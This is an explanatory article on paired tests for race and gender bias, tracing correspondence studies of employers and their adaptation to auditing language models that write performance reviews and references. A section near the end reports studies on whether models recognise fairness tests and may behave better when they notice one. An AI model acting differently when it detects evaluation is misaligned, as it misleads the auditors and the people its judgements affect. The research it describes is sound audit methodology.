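# Paired tests for race and gender bias in evaluations written by language models

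## Paired tests in hiring research and evaluations written by language models

A paired test measures discrimination by comparing the outcomes of two files that are identical except for a signal of group membership, most often a name. If a résumé consistently gets more calls from employers under the name Greg Baker than under the name Jamal Jones, the name must be the reason. British researchers published tests of this kind on employers as early as 1970. Researchers now run them on language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because managers, doctors and teachers have begun to use these models to write evaluations of people.

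Researchers use paired tests because ordinary data cannot show whether employers discriminate. Suppose a survey finds that Black workers earn less than White workers with the same schooling and years of experience. The employers who set those wages also knew things the survey left out, such as how the interview went or what the last boss said, and any of these might explain the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan start from this problem in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Occasionally a change in hiring practice offers a way around it. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse, for example, compared how women fared with orchestras before and after the orchestras adopted blind auditions, but such opportunities are rare. In a paired test, the researcher writes the application, and so knows everything the employer knew about the applicant, and then assigns the name at random.

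A paired test measures the average effect of the name on one kind of decision. It does not identify the employer's motive, because the callbacks would look the same whether the employer dislikes Black applicants or assumes that they are less productive on average.

### Human actors and written applications

Many of the earlier American tests used people, in what economists call audit studies. Researchers matched a Black or Hispanic tester with a White tester on height, age, dress and manner of speech, coached them for days, and sent both to apply for the same job. A major advantage of this design is that it can follow an application all the way to a job offer. Minority testers tended to do worse, both in getting a second interview and in getting hired afterwards.

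Bertrand and Mullainathan describe the method's weaknesses, most of which the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman had already pointed out. Coaching cannot make two testers identical. The testers also know what the study is for (in one project, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination), and those who expect unfair treatment may unintentionally behave differently in the interview. Because actors are expensive, a study can afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can largely determine the result.

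A correspondence experiment is a paired test that uses written applications instead of human actors. This removes differences in how actors behave, and the applications cost little enough to send by the thousand. But the outcome measure is cruder, because researchers see only whether the employer calls back, not who would have got the job or at what wage. They also have to signal race through a name, which some employers may not notice or may read as a sign of something else, such as social class.

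### Two experiments on American employers

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced each résumé's schools and employers with ones from the other city. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.

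They chose names that were far more common in one group than in the other on Massachusetts birth certificates. Then they ran a manipulation check, which tests whether a signal conveys the group that the researcher intended. For each name, they asked 30 people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with that name. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black on the birth certificates, but many people did not think of them as Black names. The researchers dropped names that failed the check.

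Half of the 4,870 résumés had White-sounding names and half had Black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the White-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is about what eight more years of work experience would have added. Stronger résumés did not close the gap. They raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

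No employer in this experiment saw the same résumé twice, since two copies under different names would have revealed the experiment. Instead, each résumé went out sometimes under a White name and sometimes under a Black one, so the two groups of résumés are identical only on average, with other differences averaging out over thousands of applications. This works for a labour market as a whole but much less well for any single employer. No applicant got a call for 83% of the advertisements. About 8% of employers favoured the White-named applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black-named ones, but four résumés per employer are too few to show which employers would do so again.

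In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters aimed to identify particular employers that discriminate. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. For each company, they aimed for 125 entry-level openings, each in a different county, and eight applications per opening, sent as four pairs with one Black and one White name. That makes up to 1,000 applications per company, enough for the quirks of local managers to average out. They used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, far more than Bertrand and Mullainathan had.

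Within 30 days the companies had contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. This gap is smaller than the one from 2004, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. Kline and colleagues used a statistical procedure to identify 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and they would expect about one of the 23 to be a false positive.

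Kline and colleagues found that men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but the gap between the sexes varied from company to company with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, wider than the spread for race. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and these differences cancelled out in the average. Someone who tests a language model is in a position much closer to that of Kline and colleagues than to that of Bertrand and Mullainathan, because the tester is asking about one decision-maker, or one for each model, and four files are not enough to answer that question.

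Both experiments bear on American employment law, which supplies some of the vocabulary. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the act, alleged disparate treatment in a 2019 case against a retail chain whose staff had told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. The agency alleged this the same year against a trucking firm that gave applicants a physical-abilities test.

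A paired test tests most directly for disparate treatment, since only the signal of race or sex varies. Kline and colleagues think that an employer who responds to that signal has at least nominally broken the law, though they leave open whether such statistics alone would be enough to win a case. The adverse impact ratio, another measure, is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a callback counts as a selection, the ratio is 0.67 in the 2004 experiment and 0.92 in the 2022 one.

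### Evaluations written by language models

A generated evaluation is a judgement of a person written by a language model, such as a reference, a performance review, a summary of a candidate or a comment on a piece of work. The model writes it from a dossier of supplied material about the person, which might include a résumé, a manager's notes or an essay. A cue is anything in the dossier or the instructions that signals race or gender. Names are the obvious cues, but pronouns and dialect also count.

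When large employers use language models to write evaluations, they do so most openly for performance reviews. *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* (Dellarocas, 2026) describes a system at Citi that drafts evaluations using data from across the bank, and an assistant at Boston Consulting Group that reportedly cuts the time spent writing reviews by 40%. JPMorgan lets managers draft reviews with an internal chatbot but forbids them to use AI to assign performance scores or decide pay and promotions, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). It adds that many managers elsewhere make up their own rules. In a poll of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review (TechRadar, *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?*, 2026). A similar poll a year earlier found that 41% had used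 it to draft or revise a review. Company polls like these are weak evidence and show at most that the practice is common.

The evidence on references is firmer, though narrow. Hawthorne, Tamburini and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications*, ran letters of recommendation for one surgical training programme in Connecticut through software that detects machine-written text. It flagged 5.6% of the letters from 2022–23, 5.0% from 2023–24 and 17.6% of the 250 letters from 2024–25. The first two figures are probably false positives, because an earlier evaluation found that the detector wrongly flags about 5% of human writing, and applicants for 2022–23 would mostly have collected their letters before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The rise of about twelve points in the last year is harder to explain as detector error.

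Recruiters encounter such evaluations when software screens applications for them. SHRM (2026), the American professional body for human resources, reports that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting. Common uses include résumé screening and candidate matching, either of which can produce a few written lines about each candidate. There is less evidence from education. *Faculty Perspectives on AI Integration in Anatomy Education* (2026) reports survey responses from 30 anatomy teachers in the United Arab Emirates, eight of whom had used generative AI to prepare feedback or reflections for students.

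In a hypothetical example, managers at a mid-sized insurance company keep notes on their staff through the year. Each December they paste the notes into the company's chatbot, and the model behind it drafts the yearly reviews, which the managers edit and sign. In the spring, a committee that has never met most of the staff reads the reviews and decides whom to promote. As at JPMorgan, the model gives no scores and makes no decisions.

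To test the model, a researcher takes one set of notes saying that an employee settled a large claim ahead of schedule, filed two reports late and trained three new colleagues. The model drafts a review from these notes once for Emily Walsh and once for Lakisha Washington. Unlike the applications in Boston and Chicago, the two requests can be identical except for the name, because a model that starts every request afresh has no memory of having seen the same notes before. But the test detects only the bias that the model adds. If the manager's notes about Lakisha were grudging, both drafts will be based on those grudging notes, and comparing them won't reveal the manager's bias.

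### Why a text is harder to audit than a callback

A researcher can count whether an employer calls each applicant. Scores are nearly as easy to analyze. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jiafu An and colleagues had five language models rate about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They could then average the scores for each group and calculate how many candidates would clear a cut-off of 80.

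The two drafts at the insurance company offer nothing like that. Suppose Emily's draft includes the phrase "led the training of new staff" where Lakisha's has "was always happy to help new colleagues", and the late reports appear in the last paragraph of Emily's draft but the first paragraph of Lakisha's. Both drafts are faithful to the notes. A researcher has to decide before reading them which differences in vocabulary, order, emphasis or omission matter, because two pages of prose will always differ in some way that seems meaningful afterwards.

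Language models give varying answers to an unchanged request, so two reviews would differ even if the name stayed the same. Young and Matthews (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that a researcher must measure this instability before reading any difference as bias. They cite an experiment in which a clinical system changed its chosen action in 8.7% of cases when the researchers repeated the same request. Free prose can vary in many more ways than a choice of action, so a single pair of reviews provides almost no evidence of a name's effect.

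A missed callback is itself much or all of the harm, whereas a lukewarm sentence in a review does harm only if someone acts on it. A manager might delete the sentence, and a committee might skim past it or take it as a hint. Readers do respond to generated text, at least as a whole. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025) gave medical faculty in West Virginia a mixture of human-written and AI-written letters without telling them that any were machine-made. The AI letters got an average rating of 4.14, against 3.29 for the human ones. Human letters were rated 3.63 for stronger candidates and 2.85 for weaker ones, but AI letters were rated about the same for both groups, at 4.13 and 4.17.

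This fits Dellarocas's worry that fluent drafting makes every review sound equally well founded. The committee may then stop giving weight to the wording, so a small slight would have no effect. Or it may base its decision on the few phrases that still differ, in which case a slight would matter more. The adverse impact ratio cannot be used at this stage because a review has no selection rate. The company could compute the ratio only after the promotions, when it would reflect the managers' notes and edits and the committee's preferences as well as anything the model had contributed.

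## How to build a paired test of a model that writes evaluations

### The quantity to measure

A paired test of a model estimates one number: the average, over a set of dossiers, of the outcome under one cue minus the outcome under another. At the insurance company, a dossier is one employee's notes for the year, and the cues might be a White woman's name and a Black woman's name. Suppose the outcome is the number of sentences in the draft review that credit the employee with leading or achieving something. Let Yᵢ(A) be the average number of such sentences that the model would write from dossier i under cue A if it drafted the review over and over, and let Yᵢ(B) be the same under cue B. For N dossiers, the quantity is

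D = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B)]

If the drafts contain 4.0 such sentences on average under the White names and 3.7 under the Black names, D is 0.3.

Because D has a sign, opposite differences cancel. A model that favours Emily in the claims department and Lakisha in sales could have a D of zero, so it is worth calculating D for each kind of job too. D also depends on the dossiers used in the test. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries and write recommendations for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. They define their estimate the same way and note that it describes how those models respond to those simulated applications, not a rate in any hiring market.

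### From a manager's notes to a comparison

The researcher starts by choosing a task and an outcome to measure. The task should be the company's own, with the instructions its chatbot really uses. The outcome should be fixed before the researcher reads any drafts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a study of 40,726 requests to five models. They chose one main comparison in advance and treated every other result as secondary.

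The dossiers should be real if possible. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used a public records request to get 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They kept the 801 with both a résumé and a video interview, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. The insurance company could draw a random sample of last year's notes. Invented dossiers are easier to get, but there are often few of them. Vohra and Ravikiran had 12 base profiles for each of their three fields (hiring, lending and emergency medicine), and they acknowledge that this is a weak basis for generalising.

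Next, the researcher swaps the name and every other trace of identity. If the real notes are about a man named David, they may say "he", mention his wife, or thank him for coaching the men's softball team, all of which would clash with the name Lakisha. The *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"* describes how Gaebler and colleagues removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges, mentions of a husband or wife, and references to race or appearance. They then added a new name with matching title and pronouns, and one of three similar Texas universities chosen at random.

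A simple statistical model could still predict the real applicants' race and gender about as well from the redacted files as from the originals. These remaining traces are the same in every version, so they can't create a difference by themselves, but they may weaken the effect of the name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested artificial résumés from Singapore that had no names, and found that models could infer ethnicity from the languages listed and gender from hobbies and activities. A manipulation check is therefore useful here too. Gaebler and colleagues asked each model to state the race and gender of the applicant in the altered files, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched what the researchers intended.

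Adding cues can cause more trouble than leaving some behind. Keita and colleagues gave their male and female versions different descriptions as well as different names. In one example, Ryan Allen was a "technical lead" and Emily Walker a "people manager". All five models gave the male versions higher salaries on average, but this result alone could not show whether they were responding to gender or to descriptions such as "technical lead". The researchers then took 300 of the résumés and combined each kind of name with each kind of description, using four of the models and two sets of instructions. The male descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and instructions, but the male names, titles and pronouns did so in only four. In the written recommendations, nearly all of the difference in warm and assertive adjectives came from the descriptions.

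The model then drafts each review several times, because its output varies randomly. In Gaebler and colleagues' preliminary trials, this randomness alone moved an applicant's rating by around 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Researchers often try to avoid this by setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that some variation remains even then. If the company's chatbot runs at a higher temperature, a test at zero also misses much of what its managers will see. Young and Matthews instead compared versions that shared the same random seed, the number that starts off the random choices, to minimize differences other than the patient's identity.

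Whoever codes the drafts should not know which name the model was given. Someone else can replace names and pronouns in the finished drafts with neutral placeholders before coding begins. This is just as important when the coder is a language model, since it may also respond to the name. Having a second judge code the drafts also helps. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) describes a check in which two models scored the same generated texts for bias and agreed on the direction of the change in 32 of 40 settings. Given that much disagreement, a small difference found by a single judge is weak evidence.

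A computerised coding procedure can also create a difference by itself. Keita and colleagues wanted to ignore adjectives that the models had copied from the résumés. Removing each résumé's own words would have deleted "strong" from the male texts but not the female ones, so they removed the same words from both. To check the procedure, they replaced each female text with a copy of its male twin and confirmed that the measured difference was exactly zero, as it should be.

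Finally, the researcher averages the drafts for each dossier under each cue, subtracts one average from the other, and then averages the differences over dossiers. Ten dossiers with fifty drafts each count as ten observations, because drafts from the same notes resemble each other. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a subset of the files, the Black names were on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 on a five-point scale under the original wording, against 3.39 for the comparison group. Without matching, Black applicants therefore seemed to lose 0.32 points. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01.

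### Placebo pairs

A placebo pair consists of two names from the same group, such as Emily Walsh and Claire Murphy. Any difference between their drafts comes from chance or from the particular names chosen, so researchers can use it as a baseline for the difference between the drafts for Emily and Lakisha.

Such baselines can change the conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave a model 919 medical exam questions, each about a patient. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, but rewording a sentence without changing the gender changed it in 14.1%, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias. They argue that an edit never changes gender alone, because it also changes the words, and a model may be reacting to those. Changing names has the same problem, since "Lakisha Washington" differs from "Emily Walsh" in length and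 in how often it appears in print, as well as in the race it suggests.

Several controls together can separate these explanations. *Instability Floors* (2026) describes three in a test of clinical systems. Repeating the same request shows the effect of chance alone, adding an irrelevant personal detail shows the effect of adding anything at all, and using a made-up nationality shows the effect of an unfamiliar word. At the insurance company, the researcher could rerun Emily's notes unchanged, then change the name to Claire, then to a White name as rare as Lakisha.

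How to use the baseline depends on whether the measure has a direction. A count of how often two drafts differ will be above zero even for an unbiased model, so the researcher has to compare it with the same count for placebo pairs. In D, chance differences tend to cancel because they go both ways. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applications, each with one Black name and one White name. The model gave the two applications different answers in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. It favoured the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points of all pairs. A placebo test could produce just as many disagreements, split evenly. Yang and colleagues likewise found a clear gender bias with a consistent direction when a model guessed people's occupations from short biographies,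 so some effects remain after comparison with a baseline.

Placebo pairs still matter for D, because one name may do better than another for reasons unrelated to race. If D for several placebo pairs ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, a D of 0.15 between Emily and Lakisha could also be unrelated to race.

A test that finds no gap needs a control in which the researcher adds one on purpose. Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps of known size to their rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but it could not distinguish the smaller gap from zero.

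### What is easier and harder with a model

The researcher can send a model exact duplicates and repeat them as often as the budget allows. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models the same 24,024 pairs, for a total of more than 670,000 applications, about eight times as many as Kline and colleagues sent to employers. Testing a model also doesn't take up employers' time with fictitious applicants. The low cost allows designs that would be impractical in the field. Keita and colleagues, for example, varied names and descriptions separately.

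However, the results may depend on the wording of the request. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their instructions four times by having a model translate them into another language and back, and the results changed only modestly. Changes to the setting can matter more. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports differences of less than 2% in four models given simple hiring instructions. When the researchers added a description of a real company, Meta, to yes-or-no hiring questions, three leading models showed racial differences of 6–9%, in favour of Black candidates. The differences vanished when the models had to give reasons, but returned when the instructions also told them to be highly selective. The insurance company should therefore test the instructions it uses, including any text about the firm and its standards.

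Bias can also change from one model to the next. Gao and colleagues found that the gap in favour of White names in GPT-3.5-turbo had reversed to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in a 2024 OpenAI model, and had almost disappeared in one from 2026. A result therefore applies to a specific dated version, which the researcher should record and, where the provider permits, use throughout the study. Even then, the provider may retire the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 before Keita and colleagues could include it in their follow-up experiment.

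Researchers mostly send requests to models through a programming interface, whereas the managers use a finished product that may add hidden instructions, look up company documents or remember earlier conversations. If a chatbot remembers Emily's review when it drafts Lakisha's, it is no longer working from identical requests. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording that it tests. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs the same paired test on a product and on its underlying model, so nobody knows how much these differences affect written evaluations.

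Someone who tests employers can sample from real vacancies, but there is no comparable list of decisions for a model. An outside researcher must choose which dossiers to use and how to weight each kind, and D may change with those choices. The company has an advantage here because the model will write about the company's own staff.

### Unequal spread at a hiring threshold

Heckman and Siegelman raised a deeper objection to paired tests in 1993, which applies even when the two files are identical on paper. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, explains it this way. An employer sees some of an applicant's qualities on the résumé, guesses at the rest, and calls if the total seems to exceed some bar. Suppose employers think that Black and White applicants are equally good on average in the unseen part, but that White applicants vary more. If the résumé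 is weak, only an applicant with exceptional unseen qualities would clear the bar, and the more varied group has more such people. If the résumé is strong, only an applicant with terrible unseen qualities would fail, and the more varied group has more of those too.

With normally distributed unseen qualities, the chance of a call is Φ((x − c)/σ), where x is the quality on the résumé, c is the bar, σ is the spread of the unseen part, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let σ be 1.5 for White applicants and 1 for Black applicants, the ratio Neumark uses in his simulations. If the résumés are one unit below the bar, employers call 25% of the White applicants and 16% of the Black applicants. If the résumés are one unit above it, they call 75% and 84%. So the same employers, who value both groups equally, seem to discriminate against Black applicants in one experiment and against White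 applicants in the other. A difference in spread can also hide real discrimination.

Neumark's correction needs résumés of varying quality. A better résumé raises an applicant's chances less when the unseen part of productivity varies more within the applicant's group. If a qualification adds equally to the perceived productivity of both groups, the ratio of its effects on their callbacks gives the ratio of the spreads, and the researcher can separate the effect of spread from the effect of race. The method suits Bertrand and Mullainathan's data because the researchers sent both stronger and weaker résumés, and the stronger ones helped White applicants more. Neumark estimates that the spread was 1.26 to 1.37 times as large for Black applicants, though the data are also compatible with equal spreads. On these estimates, employers' lower valuation of Black applicants lowered their callback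 rate by 7 to 9 percentage points, and the larger spread raised it by 4 to 6. The original gap of about 3 points would then understate the discrimination.

The correction's main weakness is that it assumes qualifications count equally for both groups. An employer who gives Black applicants less credit for a degree is discriminating, but under the correction this could look like a larger spread. Neumark offers a partial check. If the groups differ only in spread, the ratio should be the same for every qualification, and the Boston and Chicago data do not contradict this.

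Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction for this objection to the ten experiments with suitable data. The findings of discrimination held up in the four housing studies, but about half of the estimates in the six labour-market studies fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

For a model that answers yes or no, the objection applies in full if the model says yes only when perceived quality passes a threshold. That is an assumption about models, just as it is about employers. A numerical score is safer because, if it rises linearly with perceived quality, high and low guesses cancel in the average and their spread doesn't affect it. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes such as price quotes. But a numerical score offers less protection when many scores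 are at the top of the scale, because the scale cuts off high guesses, and it offers none when the researcher converts scores into pass and fail.

A count of the sentences about achievement in a draft behaves much like a score, but a yes-or-no code, such as whether the late reports appear in the first paragraph, can reintroduce the threshold. Even if D is zero for the count, Lakisha's drafts may vary more than Emily's, which would affect who stands out to a promotion committee.

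A researcher can observe the spread of a model's output, because a model can write fifty drafts from the same notes under each name, whereas an employer makes only one decision about an application. The researcher can also easily vary the quality of the notes, as Neumark's method requires. Using real notes helps most. Neumark and Rich point out that the bias comes from standardising résumés at one level, and would not arise if the fictitious applicants matched the real distribution of applicants. If the test uses a random sample of the company's own notes, any remaining effect of unequal spread is one that its employees would really experience.

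### Rating files separately or side by side

The tests described so far send each file to the model in its own request. A researcher can also put two or more files into one request and ask which is best. This suits a tool that ranks applicants and may reveal preferences too slight to change a score, but it also introduces new problems.

One problem with asking a model to rank candidates is that the order of the files can affect the result. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, the first one listed gained 0.11 places. That effect was at least as large as any they found for race, though the data can't show that it was reliably larger. Another problem is that the model may tie candidates whose files are identical. Their instructions allowed ties, and the models tied every set of candidates who differed only in name. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby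 or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that they were hiding a racial preference. To learn anything from rankings, the researchers had to give the candidates files of differing quality and rotate the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality and position. As in Bertrand and Mullainathan's design, the groups then match only on average.

Rating applicants one at a time can give different results from ranking them together. In Lukk's experiment on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them individually but penalised some of them when ranking them together. Vohra and Ravikiran built on that experiment and found no such reversal in hiring, lending or emergency medicine. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's in hiring, but their lending and medical data were too imprecise for that.

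Tan and colleagues compared side-by-side evaluation with separate scoring across 18 models. In the side-by-side test, they paired each résumé with a neutral one that lacked the cultural details, so they never compared two groups directly. They ran each comparison twice with the positions swapped. The average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was about the same in both formats, at 6.5 percentage points side by side and 6.3 in separate scoring. But Indian candidates did worst side by side, while Malay women did worst in separate scoring.

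The insurance company's chatbot drafts one review at a time, so the right test uses separate requests. A ranking test would evaluate a kind of tool that the company does not use.

### Whether models recognise the test

Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal are famous names in research on discrimination, and a model's training data probably include many discussions of them. A model might treat Lakisha Washington with special care because the name suggests an experiment, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. Gao and colleagues drew their names from the published lists of Bertrand and Mullainathan and of Kline and colleagues, but did not report checking whether the models recognised them.

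Vohra and Ravikiran also examined whether models can tell that a request is a test, by showing them earlier requests and asking what the purpose had been. When four identical files had differed only in name, the models picked a fairness test from a list of options every time, and described the request as one in their own words 89% of the time. But the list seems to have prompted some of these answers. For requests to rank files of varying quality, the models chose the fairness option 70% of the time when the names differed in race and 74% when they did not. In their own words, they mentioned a fairness test in only 2% of these cases.

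These figures come from requests with four candidates side by side, which are much more conspicuous as tests than a request to review one employee. They don't show that recognising a test changes a model's judgements. Vohra and Ravikiran could not test this, because the files that the models nearly always recognised were also the ones that they always tied. The differences are larger with realistic company descriptions, which may be because models behave better when they notice a test, but could also be just a response to the extra text.

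A model that recognizes the test may write different evaluations, but this has not been tested. Sending the files separately, with the company's usual instructions, makes the test less obvious. The researcher can check for the effect of famous names with another placebo pair, matching Lakisha Washington with a Black woman's name that does not appear in the well-known studies. If the drafts for the two names differ consistently, the name's fame may be the reason, and the researcher should repeat the main comparison without the famous name.

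## Studies of names as signals of race and gender

A paired test that changes only a name measures the effect of the name, which may differ from the effect of race or gender. Readers may also take a name as a sign of age or social class, or may find it unfamiliar. If Lakisha's reviews are worse than Emily's, any of these could be the reason. For more than twenty years, social scientists have studied how people interpret names. Research on how language models interpret them is recent, and its findings conflict.

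### What people infer from names

Black and White parents in the United States often choose different first names. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, measured this with records of more than 16 million births in California from 1961 to 2000. They gave each name a score for each year of birth:

score = 100 × P(name | Black) / [P(name | Black) + P(name | White)]

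Here P(name | Black) is the share of Black babies who received the name, and P(name | White) is the share of White babies who did. A name equally common in both groups scores 50, one four times as common among Black babies scores 80, and one that no White baby received scores 100. The average score of Black children's names rose from 60.9 in 1961–67 to 71.0 in 1989–2000.

Much of the change in naming came within about seven years in the early 1970s, and Fryer and Levitt think the Black Power movement is the most likely cause. In racially segregated neighbourhoods, the typical Black girl's name went from twice as common among Black babies as among White ones to more than twenty times as common. Meanwhile, about a quarter of Black families moved towards the names that White parents chose. Because different kinds of families made these choices, a first name became a strong signal of socioeconomic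 status among Black Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s. It predicted family background even after the researchers accounted for the kind of information that appears on a résumé.

The link between names and status depends on the period. *The Mortality Consequences of Distinctively Black Names* uses more than three million death certificates from four states, dated between 1802 and 1970. In those records, Black men with distinctively Black names lived over a year longer than other Black men.

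Fryer and Levitt found no convincing evidence that a distinctively Black name harms a person's later life, once they accounted for family background. This seems to conflict with the callback experiments, but Fryer and Levitt suggest that both findings can hold because an employer who discriminates will see the applicant's race at the interview anyway, so a neutral name would only delay the rejection. This argument doesn't apply to the insurance company, where the promotion committee never meets most of the employees and a name in the notes may be the only sign of race available to the committee or the model.

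In five surveys, with between about 1,000 and 5,600 respondents each, Americans tended to think that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes. Bertrand and Mullainathan, however, found little evidence that the employers in their experiment inferred social class from the names. Both findings could be right, since an employer who can read an applicant's schooling and work history on a résumé has less need to guess at them.

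In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal*, Gaddis (2017) tested whether people recognise the race that researchers intend a name to signal. Of the 89 name-based correspondence experiments Gaddis found, fewer than one in five had first tested how people perceived the names. More than a third had reused the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a similar well-known list. In an online survey, Gaddis showed each of 7,881 people in the United States 20 first names from a pool of 200, sometimes with a surname.

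The names came from New York birth records, which list the mother's race and education. Even famous names were imperfect signals of race. About 80% of the children named Jamal had Black mothers, but only 56% of those named Keisha did. Gaddis also used the records to separate race from class. About 92% of the boys named either DaQuan or Jabari had Black mothers, but only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari.

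Respondents were less likely to see a name as Black if educated Black mothers favoured it. Jalen and Nia, for example, were weaker signals of race than Tanisha. A researcher who uses a manipulation check to keep only the names that nearly everyone recognises as Black will therefore tend to keep names from less educated families, which strengthens the signal of class along with the signal of race. Without the check, a test that compares Bria with Allison might find no discrimination only because Bria is a weak signal of race. Gaddis has argued that careless choice of names explains much of the disagreement between experiments on employers, according to *Black Names Aren't That Simple*, an article in the sociology magazine Contexts.

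Surnames can strengthen the signal, but few are distinctive. Among the 1,000 most common American surnames, Gaddis counts nine that belong mostly to Black people. Crabtree and Chykina (2018), in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies*, add that the chance that someone with a given surname is Black also depends on the area's racial makeup. The same surname may therefore be a stronger signal that someone is Black in notes from a Chicago office than in notes from rural Maine.

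Names also suggest age, because fashions change. A test that compares Bessie with Brynley varies the employee's apparent age as well as her race. Names also differ in familiarity. Nearly 30% of the Black girls in Fryer and Levitt's records had a name that no other child born in California that year received, compared with about 5% of White children. If a researcher drew names at random from these records, many of the Black names would be new to any reader, who might react to the unfamiliar name rather than to race.

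Many Black Americans have names that do not suggest any race. In New York, only 18.9% of Black children born between 1994 and 2012 had a name given by more Black mothers than White mothers. In California, more than half of Black children had a name that scored above 80, which means Black children were more than four times as likely as White children to have it. The figures differ partly because the New York measure compares numbers of people and the California score compares rates. Where White babies outnumber Black babies by four to one, a name that scores 80 belongs to as many White children as Black children.

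### Four kinds of cue in advice questions

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion about a model. They started with 501 questions in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether something that happened to them is illegal. None of the answers should depend on the user's race or gender. They varied the wording, jobs and cities, then added cues, to produce 14.8 million prompts.

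The study used four kinds of cue. One was a first name in the sort of note that a chatbot keeps about its user, such as "User name is Tyrone". The names came from three published lists, with 50 names from each list for every combination of race and gender. The second was an explicit label in the same kind of note, such as "User is a Black male". The third was a real person's earlier conversation with a chatbot, placed before the question. The fourth was dialect, which signalled only race. The study translated the questions into African American Vernacular English and compared the answers with those to the original questions in standard English.

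The three models were GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For each question, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave with no cue, then calculated how strongly the shifts from different cues correlated across questions. For Black users, and similarly for White users, the shifts from different lists of names correlated almost perfectly, at 0.99. Shifts from names and explicit labels correlated at 0.84, those from earlier conversations and other cues at about 0.7, and those from dialect and other cues at only 0.49.

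The shifts for Black names and White names also correlated at about 0.99, which makes the agreement between name lists less impressive. Most of the shift seems to come from adding a note with a name in it, whatever the name. Across all cues, the kind of cue mattered more than the group it pointed to. The shifts for Black and White users under the same cue correlated at 0.98, while the shifts for one group under different cues correlated at 0.66.

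Tonneau and colleagues compared the average outcomes for Black and White users in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which group did better, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender in eight of the nine. The result for a single cue went against the direction found with most cues in the same combination in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

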